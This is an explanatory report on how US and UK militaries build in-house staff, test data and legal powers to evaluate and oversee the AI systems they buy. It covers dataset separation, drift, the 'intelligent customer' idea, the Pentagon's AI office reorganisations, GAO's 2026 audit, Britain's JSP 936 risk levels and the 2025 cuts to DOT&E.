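# How militaries build in-house capacity to evaluate and oversee the AI systems they buy

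## What a military must be able to judge when it buys AI

Armed forces get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. The products range from planning software for staff officers to models that pick out objects in video. Before any of them goes into use, somebody has to decide whether it works well enough. In-house evaluation capacity is the staff, data, computers and contract terms that let the buyer make that judgement on its own evidence. Oversight means continuing to check the system after delivery, once soldiers rely on it, and taking it out of use if it fails.

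Buyers now have less time to make these judgments. In the UK, contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years to award, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Since April 2026, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has used a three-month process for software and AI. Members of Parliament had pressed for a similar change. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025), one speaker argued that spending 10 to 15 years on a ship, tank or aircraft no longer suits a world that runs on software, and that the MOD "must be a better customer". The slower process gave officials years to learn what they were buying. With three months, they need to have the means of judging a product in place before the supplier offers it.

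### Why AI is not like a vehicle

An army can check much of a truck's specification with a weighbridge and a test track. If one truck can climb a given slope with a given load, the next one built very probably can too. Conventional software is harder to test, but a programmer wrote its rules, so a tester can trace a requirement to the code that implements it.

Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, breaks that trace. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that developers run many examples through a model and correct its wrong outputs instead of writing the procedure themselves. The corrections adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a single one generally has no plain meaning in terms of the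 task. Small changes in the input can alter the output. The guidebook concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, says that with machine learning the trace often disappears at the level of detailed software requirements, which makes it hard to show that the software does what the wider system needs.

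Suppose an army buys a model to find vehicles in drone video. The model draws a box around anything it classes as a vehicle in each frame, and an analyst looks at the boxes. According to the supplier's brochure, the model flags 90 percent of the frames that contain a vehicle and wrongly flags 5 percent of those that do not. These figures record how the model did on one collection of images, and they are not specifications in the way that a truck's top speed and fuel consumption are.

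How many of a model's alarms are right depends on how often vehicles appear in the images, as an invented example shows. Suppose the supplier tested the model on 1,000 frames, half of them with a vehicle in view. The model flags 450 of the 500 frames with vehicles and 25 of the 500 without, so about 95 percent of its alarms are right. The army then flies over empty country, where only 20 frames in 1,000 contain a vehicle. At the same two rates, the model flags 18 of those 20 frames and 49 of the other 980, so only about 27 percent of its alarms are right. The analyst spends most of the shift checking false alarms. The supplier's use of so many frames with vehicles isn't cheating. JSP 936 notes that developers may have to over-represent rare classes in their data so that the model classifies them properly.

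That example assumed that both rates would hold after the move, but they may well get worse. A model trained on images of summer desert from one make of camera may do much worse over snow or through a different lens. This is why the Ministry of Defence gives matching sensors as an example of what makes training data accurate.

An AI system's performance can also change after delivery because its inputs, its users or the model itself have changed. This is called drift. CSIS warns that a system which tested well can fail six months into operational use. In the drone case, the enemy might start parking under trees, or the supplier might send an update. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, warns that retraining on the same data can yield a different model. It also tells evaluators to consider what happens when engineers compress a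 model to fit a different computer, such as the small one on board a drone. Drift can be harder to notice than wear in a truck, because the model's output still looks normal.

Vehicle detection is still one of the easier things to judge, since a person can look at a frame and see whether the box is right. AI agents are harder to judge because they pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own sources and tools, and many keep a memory between sessions. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system's behaviour repeats and that test evidence stays current. Agents weaken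 all eight. For example, an agent with a memory differs from one week to the next even when nobody has updated it. The American manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and leaves out generative AI until test procedures mature, so it does not yet cover these agents.

### What the supplier knows

The firm that built the vehicle detector knows where the training images came from, what the weather was like in them, and whether its labellers counted a half-hidden lorry as a vehicle. It also knows how many versions it trained before choosing this one, what confidence score triggers an alarm, and which parts came from other companies. The army knows only what it read in the brochure and saw at the demonstration, where the supplier probably picked the footage.

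One piece of this matters more than the rest, namely which images the supplier used for what. The Department of Defense's manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | What it is for | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings | Developers |
| Test | Assessing the finished model | Developers and testers |
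| Independent test | Assessing the model on examples that appear in none of the other sets, including unfamiliar ones | Testers only |

The last row exists because a developer who can see the test images will tend to choose whichever version of the model does best on them, perhaps without meaning to. The score then overstates how well the model will do on other images. British policy calls for the same separation under different names, with "verification data" belonging to a separate verification team. So when a supplier reports a result on "held-out" data, the army should ask who controlled that data.

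The army knows things the supplier does not, such as where the drones will fly and, to some extent, how the enemy hides vehicles. Much of this is secret, and the Ministry of Defence points out that many AI suppliers are new to defence. Only the buyer can properly set the operating conditions, meaning the stated range of places, inputs and uses for which a system is approved (UK policy calls this the operational design domain). So even an honest supplier cannot put together a good independent test set by itself.

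### From test results to a fielding decision

Testing produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. The fielding decision, which Richard and colleagues call the "determination", depends on that judgement as well as on operational need, cost and schedule. An authority outside the test organisation usually makes this decision.

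In the drone case, testers run the model on the army's own frames and record that it finds 70 percent of the vehicles parked under trees. Evaluators compare this with the requirement of 85 percent and report that the model falls short. A commander who expects an attack next week may field it anyway, for open ground only, because tired analysts working alone would miss more. The testers, evaluators and commander have all done their jobs properly. But if the evaluators know the commander is in a hurry and write that the model broadly meets the requirement, the commander takes the same risk without knowing it.

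Militaries also divide testing by purpose. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification. Operational testing measures whether real users can do the mission with it in realistic conditions. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* describes operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". The Pentagon's archived summary, *Title 10 US Code*, adds that the equipment must be for "typical military users" and that the term includes evaluating the results. The director named in the statute heads DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent overseer of operational testing.

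A vehicle detector can reach its specified detection rate on stored images and still fail in use. The radio link may degrade the picture, or, after 49 of 67 alarms prove false, the analyst may stop looking at the detector's boxes. No score computed on stored images would reveal the second problem, because it arises from how the analyst and the model work together.

An assurance case combines all this into a claim that the system is acceptable, the evidence for the claim, and the argument linking the two. For the detector, the claim might be that analysts can rely on it for a first look at open ground in daylight. The evidence is the test score. The argument must include a reason to believe that the test frames resemble the frames the drone will actually send, and people tend to leave this reason out. Richard and colleagues' main concern is that a programme can complete every required test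 and still have no good reason to expect the tested behaviour in the field.

### The intelligent customer

An intelligent customer is a buyer able to specify, test and challenge what a supplier offers without relying on the supplier's word. The idea developed in British defence and nuclear engineering, well before anyone applied it to AI. In an early article, *The Ministry of Defence as a Customer*, Rear-Admiral Haynes called the MOD "a very demanding and knowledgeable customer". The phrase "intelligent customer" was in use by November 1994. In *The Intelligent Customer*, two Royal Navy officers, Shiffner and Mason, told a naval conference that the term had no generally agreed definition and proposed defining it as the ability to specify a requirement and then ensure delivery to an agreed standard, on time and within budget.

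Shiffner and Mason's example of failure was the 996 naval radar. The MOD had left most of the design to the contractor, assuming that the contractor would also take on the risk. Five years after the radar entered service, the Navy concluded that it could not meet its operational requirement and that fixing it would take at least five more years. In-house knowledge could also prevent excessive caution. When the manufacturer of the Sea King helicopter wanted to realign the tail rotor drive, which would have grounded the whole fleet, the military's engineers challenged the need for it and kept the helicopters flying. Shiffner and Mason were defending their own organisation against staff cuts, so they had reason to choose flattering examples. But the radar case made no one look good, and it shows that buyers could fail to understand what they had bought long before machine learning.

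Nuclear safety regulators defined the idea more precisely. After an audit in January 2000, they told British Energy, which ran nuclear power stations, to develop policies on its use of contractors, including its "intelligent customer" requirements, as Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* reports. The current guide for British nuclear inspectors, ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), describes an organisation that can understand where work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and evaluate and accept the result. The operator must have this capability within its organisation, but may include contractors in it if they train and work under the operator's arrangements. "In-house" therefore depends more on who controls the staff than on who pays them.

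Shiffner and Mason argued against hiring a second company to judge the first, because firms do not keep expertise they cannot fully use and no contractor's purpose is to serve the Navy's interests. CSIS expects the MOD's own capacity to struggle as purchases grow, and recommends that the ministry also buy testing from accredited firms independent of the supplier. That seems sensible, but somebody in the ministry still has to be able to tell good testing from bad. *Intelligent customer capability*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets a useful standard for this. An organisation that pays for a safety analysis must be able to check the contractor's qualifications and method, ask appropriate questions, and understand the limits of the answer, though it need not be able to do the analysis itself.

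To be an intelligent customer for the vehicle detector, a military needs some people who understand how models fail and some who know how drone units work. According to CSIS, Parliament's Defence Committee found in 2025 that AI expertise had limited reach into the MOD's buying decisions. The military also needs test data that no supplier has seen, made up of frames from its own drones and labelled by its own analysts. It needs secure computing to run the model on secret imagery without sending that imagery to the supplier.

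Fourth, a military needs the contractual right to run the model, examine the data and algorithms behind it, and test it again after each update. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) advises that contracts should consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life. But according to CSIS, the MOD's standard conditions were written for patents, designs and technical documents, without training data or model parameters in mind.

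Finally, a military needs someone with the authority to refuse a system. JSP 936 requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside the MOD as in AI made within it, and forbids adoption where the uncertainty in the assurance itself presents too much risk. Evaluators who can only advise cannot enforce that rule, and the detector may go into service even if they find every fault in it.

These needs explain why the capacity to judge AI is separate from the capacity to build or buy it. A military laboratory may train a good vehicle detector but have no independent images to test it on. A procurement branch may run a fair competition and sign a contract within three months, yet have no staff who can tell whether the winning model works. A small test team with the right footage can expose the failures of a model it could not have built. The skills overlap, since people who have trained models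 have a better idea of where models fail. But having many AI engineers or a large AI budget is weak evidence that a military can judge what it buys.

### The main bodies

| Body | Country | Role | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's central AI office: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (2018 to 2022), then the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 | US | Issues guidance on testing AI and supplies shared tools | Pentagon leadership |
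| DOT&E | US | Oversees operational testing | Secretary of Defense; also reports to Congress |
| Operational test agencies | US | Run operational tests for their own services | Their military departments |
| Defense Innovation Unit | US | Contracts with commercial technology firms for military prototypes | Pentagon leadership |
| Project Maven | US | Applies AI to drone imagery and other intelligence | Pentagon offices that have changed over time |
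| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | US | Audits federal bodies | Congress |
| Defence AI Centre | UK | Gives technical guidance on AI across the MOD | MOD |
| Responsible AI Senior Officers | UK | Ensure that AI projects in their part of the MOD have proper assurance | Heads of their organisations |
| AI Security Institute | UK | Tests advanced AI models for the civilian government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
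| Israel Defense Forces | Israel | Develop and use AI for intelligence and targeting | The government, through the defence minister |

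## Choosing between one central office and officers in every branch

A military that wants its own testers, test data, secure computers and contract experts can gather them in one office that serves the whole ministry, or it can make the army, navy, air force and supporting agencies each judge what they buy. The United States started with a central office in 2018. The United Kingdom wrote one policy for the whole Ministry of Defence and told each part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for following the policy.

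If an army, a navy and an air force are all considering the vehicle detector, a central office can write the scoring software once and run the detector on images from all three. Separate teams would each write their own software and probably set different pass marks, and the air force might never hear that the army had found the model useless over snow. But the central testers may never have sat with a drone crew. If nobody sends them footage from the navy's cameras, even careful tests will measure how the detector performs in conditions the navy does not face.

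In practice, both countries mix the two approaches. The Pentagon issues central guidance but leaves the services and agencies to carry out most of it, and Britain also has central AI bodies.

### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's test team

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) by memo in June 2018 and put it under the department's chief information officer. The center was to develop AI, get it into operational use, and coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

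In May 2020, the JAIC said its test, evaluation and assessment team tested every AI product the center worked on, first the algorithm, then the whole system, then its use in operations. The team had also bought a test harness for the center's logistics projects, which is software that runs different suppliers' models on the same government-held data and scores them the same way.

A test harness can compare, for example, different suppliers' finished models for predicting when a helicopter part will fail. It runs every model on the same maintenance records, for which the testers already know the outcomes, and counts how many failures each one caught and how many sound parts it flagged. The testers then recommend which model to field. Suppliers do not choose the records or the measure of success. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) ran its harness on a computing platform that its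 projects shared, and planned to extend the harness to other projects and eventually to testers across the department.

Most of the cost of a test harness comes at the start, from writing the software and collecting records with known outcomes. Scoring each additional model costs little, so a central office that tests many suppliers' models can justify the expense more easily than an air base that buys one model every few years. The central office's testers also gain experience from seeing many models fail.

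The JAIC was advertising its own work, and it gave no figures for how many models the team had tested or turned down. It admitted that it was short of staff, and Jane Pinelis, who led the team, was trying to recruit more testers and analysts. The team also worked for an organisation whose main job was getting AI into use, so its superiors had a reason to prefer good results.

### Three reorganisations in five years

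In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the JAIC in 2022. Hicks wanted the new chief to have more power, and the chief reported directly to the deputy secretary. The job was also much wider, covering data, analytics and digital services, so testing AI became one of many duties.

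Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the office down again in August 2025, making it report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg argued in a memo that this would link AI research more closely to its use in the field and settle who would pay for the department's shared AI platforms. CRS calls the change "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the JAIC, said it signaled to the forces that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters replied that one official would now oversee AI from laboratory to battlefield.

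Shanahan had built the organisation, so he had reason to defend its standing. But the Defense Innovation Unit had already had the same experience. Senior officials reportedly said that reporting to the research and engineering chief had "impeded its influence", and in the defence act for 2024 Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. A good team can test a model at any level of the hierarchy, so rank probably matters less for the tests themselves than for persuading a service to take a bad result seriously.

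In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its programmes would continue uninterrupted. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the redesigned website named only Stanley and one deputy, while earlier versions had listed other officials. Pentagon spokespeople declined to describe the office's other senior posts or to confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty.

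The new name changes no rules on AI. People inside the Pentagon presumably have other ways to find a colleague, but suppliers, members of Congress and allied governments can no longer learn from the website who heads testing, or whether anyone does.

### What GAO found in October 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed outside check on this arrangement, on 14 October 2026. The report covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy so that the forces will adopt it faster. This includes testing but is broader. Officials told GAO that the central office's Responsible AI Division was assigned to build trust through assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring.

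GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI use case, meaning one specific task for which it uses AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The department had reported 378 use cases by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO therefore warned that nobody should generalise from ten. The main answers appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

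| GAO's finding | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Reported no requirements that matched the department's Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

More respondents reported having a committee than knowing what might go wrong. The three who did not know about monitoring may have been unaware of an existing plan. The answers date from the summer of 2025.

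A single branch could hardly fix two of the problems that the services raised. The Marine Corps told GAO that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that it could not see the data, algorithms or other characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. A central office could build a version of the tools for classified systems, or negotiate with suppliers for access on behalf of all the services.

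GAO found that the central office had few people to do either. A 2023 memo had authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the same figure. Three people meant one for every 126 reported use cases, while a full team would have had one for about every 38. The office may employ testers outside these posts, but a group of this size can only write methods and answer questions, and cannot check what the branches do. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured after its 2025 move.

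The office also let its main forum lapse. The Responsible AI Working Council, which had brought the branches together since May 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four of the ten components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, was designing its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out how other services had designed theirs. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

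In 2022 the Pentagon divided its Responsible AI plan into 64 tasks. According to EconoTimes, the central office's records listed 29 of them as unfinished in April 2026. The department's January 2026 strategy, as GAO describes it, put speed first and redefined Responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A buyer may reasonably want a supplier's restrictions removed, but removing them does not show whether the model works.

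GAO recommended that the office give the council a charter and deal with its staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email, and GAO lists both as open. GAO also suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to act on earlier recommendations. One of these was to set a timeline for defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but by September 2025 it had given GAO nothing further.

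The audit is evidence against both models, because the branches had uneven safeguards and most posts in the centre that should have helped them were vacant. But the vacancies also show a particular weakness of central offices, since one reorganisation at the top can leave every branch without help at the same time.

### The assessment team Congress ordered

In December 2025, before GAO finished, the US Congress tried to strengthen the central office. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-functional team for assessing AI models, led by the head of the central AI office. Its members come from the services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff, and the information technology and research offices. The team must write one assessment framework for the whole department, covering performance standards, test procedures, documentation, security and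 how long an assessment stays valid.

The team was due to be set up by 1 June 2026. By January 2027 the Secretary must name "functional leads", organisations that know a particular field well enough to set standards for AI in it. The framework is due by June 2027, and the Secretary must use it to assess all major AI systems by January 2028. The team closes at the end of 2030, after handing its duties to another part of the department.

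It is unclear whether the team exists. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced it, and the deadline passed six months ago. The act requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of each completed step, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

If the team exists, it has an awkward timetable. The Pentagon gets about a year to write the framework and then seven months to apply it to every major system. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. That excludes a vehicle detector used by 40 analysts, even if commanders choose targets partly from its output, while an office application with thousands of users could easily qualify. The act also sets no consequence for a system that does badly in its assessment.

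Even so, the framework could help the branches a great deal. It would give the army and navy a common pass mark, and the act lets the Pentagon reuse other federal agencies' assessments. The team is also meant to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, which is close to what Britain already does. CRS's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the same act creates a task force on isolated test environments for AI and a steering committee on its future. Both will presumably need the same few experts as the team.

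The central office may also soon have more reports to review. A Senate bill from October 2026 would require firms with Pentagon AI contracts of $100 million or more to report security incidents within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These reports help only if someone at the Pentagon can judge whether a supplier's explanation of a failure makes sense.

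### Britain's five risk levels

The British policy, JSP 936, starts from the organisation that will own the risk. Every team that develops or uses AI within its scope must assess the ethical risk at the outset, and again when the project changes materially. "Ethical" covers a lot here, including reliability, harm to people and whether a human stays responsible. The team weighs the likelihood of harm against its impact and arrives at one of five ratings, which decides who must approve the project:

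| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant in the MOD; ministers in exceptional cases |
| Severe | The same |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |
| Minor | The same |

The Ministry of Defence notes that a project may have to go to a senior committee or to ministers even if it falls below the usual financial thresholds. This suits AI, since cheap software can influence a decision to open fire. The ministry gives special attention to AI with "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and to novel or contentious uses.

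However, the team that wants a system also makes the first judgement of how dangerous it is. The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose an army team wants to buy the vehicle detector and assumes that an analyst will check every box it draws. The team therefore rates the risk as moderate, and the army approves the purchase itself. If the analyst later stops checking because most alarms are false, the rating stays moderate until somebody reassesses it.

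The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research arm, built a toolkit to make these judgements more consistent. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) say that it begins with a quick triage and maps the answers to the approval levels, so that a team can see who needs to own the risk. The public cannot check how well the toolkit works, because the part of JSP 936 that contains it is not generally available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of ethics cards made with Dstl.

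A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each organisation oversees all this and must make sure that AI projects have proper assurance. The organisation's board must send the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. When a system moves from a development team to a fighting unit, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. The same applies to foreign systems and data. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain gained access in August 2026 to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its military AI. Under JSP 936, the officer whose organisation uses such data must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

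Two central bodies support the officers. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy, and the Defence AI Centre gives technical guidance and works out what training people need. JSP 936 also requires users to take a system out of service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds in operation, and to keep it out until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

The policy's cover note calls many of the requirements an "aiming point", and tells teams that cannot yet meet them to understand the risk and plan how to comply. This flexibility makes sense for a new policy whose supporting tools were unfinished. It also helps explain why Cole and Wilkinson were still asking for mandatory testing two years later.

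### What the officers and the Defence Committee reported

Seventeen organisations had named an officer by October 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the officers' first statements. The organisations range from the Army and the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The officers' role is "strategic and facilitative", and they depend on other people for technical work such as developing, testing and certifying AI.

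The main difficulty in every statement was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. Some officers relied on technical experts who helped them on top of their normal jobs, which worked for a few projects but will not work for many. The officers also wanted more consistent contract terms. The Ministry of Defence warned that without such terms and more experts, organisations risk duplicating each other's work, especially those that lack "the maturity to act as intelligent customers".

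The ministry was assessing itself and had an incentive to report favorably, so its admissions about skills and duplication are more believable than its praise. It said that governance matched the level of AI activity, but it gave no count of systems and no example of an officer stopping one. Comparison with the Pentagon is also harder because GAO's auditors spent two years looking for gaps in the American arrangement, while the British officers have had no comparable public audit.

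After an inquiry, the House of Commons Defence Committee reported in January 2025 that responsibility for AI in the UK Ministry of Defence was "diffuse". The trade body techUK told the committee that the army, navy and air force each had their own AI centres, and that nobody was sure whether the Defence AI Centre could make them adopt a particular approach. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe said that the three services sometimes worked separately on similar problems. The Defence AI Centre was headed by a one-star officer, which the committee took as a sign that the centre had limited influence. Some witnesses did not know whether the centre had a physical office.

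Witnesses disagreed about who should lead the work on AI. Two engineering firms, KBR and Frazer-Nash, wanted a senior official to coordinate it. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought an official in charge of AI alone would produce "a lot of conferences", and preferred to give the job to the Chief of the Defence Staff, who commands all three services. The Defence Committee agreed with Stringer that the Chief of the Defence Staff should lead, and asked for the Defence AI Centre to have its own premises.

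This evidence relates only indirectly to evaluation. The committee took oral evidence in early 2024, before the MOD published JSP 936, and it chose not to examine safety and accountability because a House of Lords committee had just done so. Many of its witnesses sold AI to the military and mostly wanted it to buy faster. But the officers described duplicated work more than a year later, so the new policy had not ended the duplication.

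The policy also hasn't given the ministry a full view of its own AI. A freedom of information request showed in 2026 that the MOD does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This may not break any rule, because JSP 936 excludes common office tools where the risk is low. But if one tool keeps making the same mistake in ten offices, each office may treat it as a one-off. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence complains more broadly about secrecy, dependence on contractors and weak safeguards.

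### Which work to share and which to leave in the branches

The two records suggest putting testing in a central office and accountability in each agency. A pipeline agency can name an officer to answer for its AI, but it would hardly have enough work for a team of machine-learning testers. Test harnesses, secure computing and people who know how models fail are expensive to acquire and useful to every agency, so it makes sense to share them.

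Contract experience is also worth sharing. In a separate GAO study of AI purchases across the US government, Pentagon officials said they were not prepared to collect lessons, such as useful terms on data rights and testing, because no policy required it. If lessons aren't collected, one service may not think to ask for the right to re-test a model after every update, even if another service has won that right from the same supplier.

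Other work belongs with the people who use the system. The navy knows what its cameras pick up and which mistakes would endanger a ship. Its sailors have to take part in any realistic trial, and they will be the first to notice if the system gets worse. The Ministry of Defence says it has had early success with working-level Responsible AI officers, who report problems upward much as safety officers report accidents. These officers don't need to build a test harness, but they do need to know when to call the testers, who need enough staff to respond.

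A shared test team also needs protection from the next reorganisation. Feinberg moved the Pentagon's whole central AI office with a memo. CRS points out that Congress could set the office's reporting line in law, as it did for the Defense Innovation Unit.

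## Protecting evaluators from those who want the system fielded

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about two-thirds of the civilian posts at DOT&E, which oversees the Pentagon's operational testing. DOT&E had looked much safer from reorganisation than the central AI office, because Congress created DOT&E by statute in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York did badly in tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

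Evaluators need protection because most of the people around them want the system approved. The programme manager has a delivery date, the supplier wants the next payment, and the commander may need the system. They can put pressure on evaluators without acting in bad faith. If the team testing a vehicle detector works for the colonel who promised it by spring, a remark from the colonel that another month of trials over snow would be inconvenient could be enough to make the team skip them.

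### Five protections and DOT&E's version of each

An outsider can judge an evaluator's independence by asking who receives its findings, who sets its budget, what data it can get, whether it must report to the legislature, and who can remove its staff. American law gave the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) some protection on each of these points.

The U.S. Code lets the director take a finding straight to the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary without anyone else's approval, and makes the director and staff independent of every official responsible for buying. The reporting line used to be stronger. Amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* show that until 1993 the director reported to the Secretary personally, with no review in between. Congress removed that requirement and added the right to communicate directly a year later.

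The President's budget must list DOT&E's money separately, so Congress can see a cut before it votes. But each weapons programme pays for its own tests, and a programme short of cash might plan a cheap test. The director therefore must approve a major programme's test plan in writing, including the projected funding, before operational testing starts. This rule appears in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, an annotated copy of the statute. The same law bars a supplier's employees from helping to run the operational test of their own product, unless they would be doing the same job in combat.

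DOT&E has a right to any record or data in the department that the director considers necessary, and it can send observers to any operational test. The right covers only what the department holds, so for an AI system it does not extend to training data that the supplier never handed over. The Air Force described a similar problem to GAO, saying that it could not see inside suppliers' proprietary models.

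The director must send Congress a summary of the year's testing by 31 January, including an unclassified version. After testing a major programme, the director also reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees get the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but not edit it.

The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, without regard to party, and must give Congress reasons for removing the director. Nobody below the director has similar protections. When Hegseth made the cuts, the law required only "sufficient professional staff", without specifying their number or rank.

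DOT&E has no veto over fielding. The statute requires only that the director's report reach the Secretary and Congress before full production, although the CBS News story *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* describes full production as needing the office's signoff. The Secretary can buy a system even after the director reports that it is unsuitable for combat. DOT&E's influence therefore depends heavily on other people reading its reports. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon buying under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. When the office publishes a shortfall, the press reports it and Congress questions the service about it.

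### The cuts of May 2025

In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and at most one senior executive. He put the existing senior executives on leave and ended all contractor support within seven days. Carroll Quade, until then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, took over the director's duties.

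The memo did not change the director's legal powers. Quade could still demand any record and write to Congress, but had about a third as many civilian posts as before for staff to review those records.

Hegseth gave efficiency as the reason for cutting most of DOT&E's staff. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cited several anonymous sources who gave another reason, that senior leaders were angry because DOT&E had just put Golden Dome, President Trump's $175 billion missile defence project, on its oversight list. The sources also described long-standing friction with the services, so Golden Dome was at most the final trigger. If their account is right, DOT&E was cut for doing the job Congress created it to do, but nobody has confirmed the account on the record.

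GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) counts the authorised civilian posts in each unit. The last two rows below show the number of programmes on the oversight list (265 in fiscal 2024, 173 in fiscal 2025) and the number of programmes per post.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
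| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total posts** | **89** | **30** | **45** |
| Programmes on the list | 265 | 173 to 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per post | 3.0 | 5.8 to 8.8 | 3.8 |

The June 2025 figure is a range because the list of programmes shrank at some point during the fiscal year. By January 2026 the ratio looks almost healthy, at just under four programmes per post, compared with three before the cuts.

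Much of that recovery came from shortening the list. If all 265 programmes had stayed on it, each of the 45 posts would cover 5.9 programmes. Some removals were harmless, since DOT&E doesn't need to watch a programme that has finished testing or that the Pentagon has cancelled. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for four years, so a fall of 92 in one year was probably more than normal turnover.

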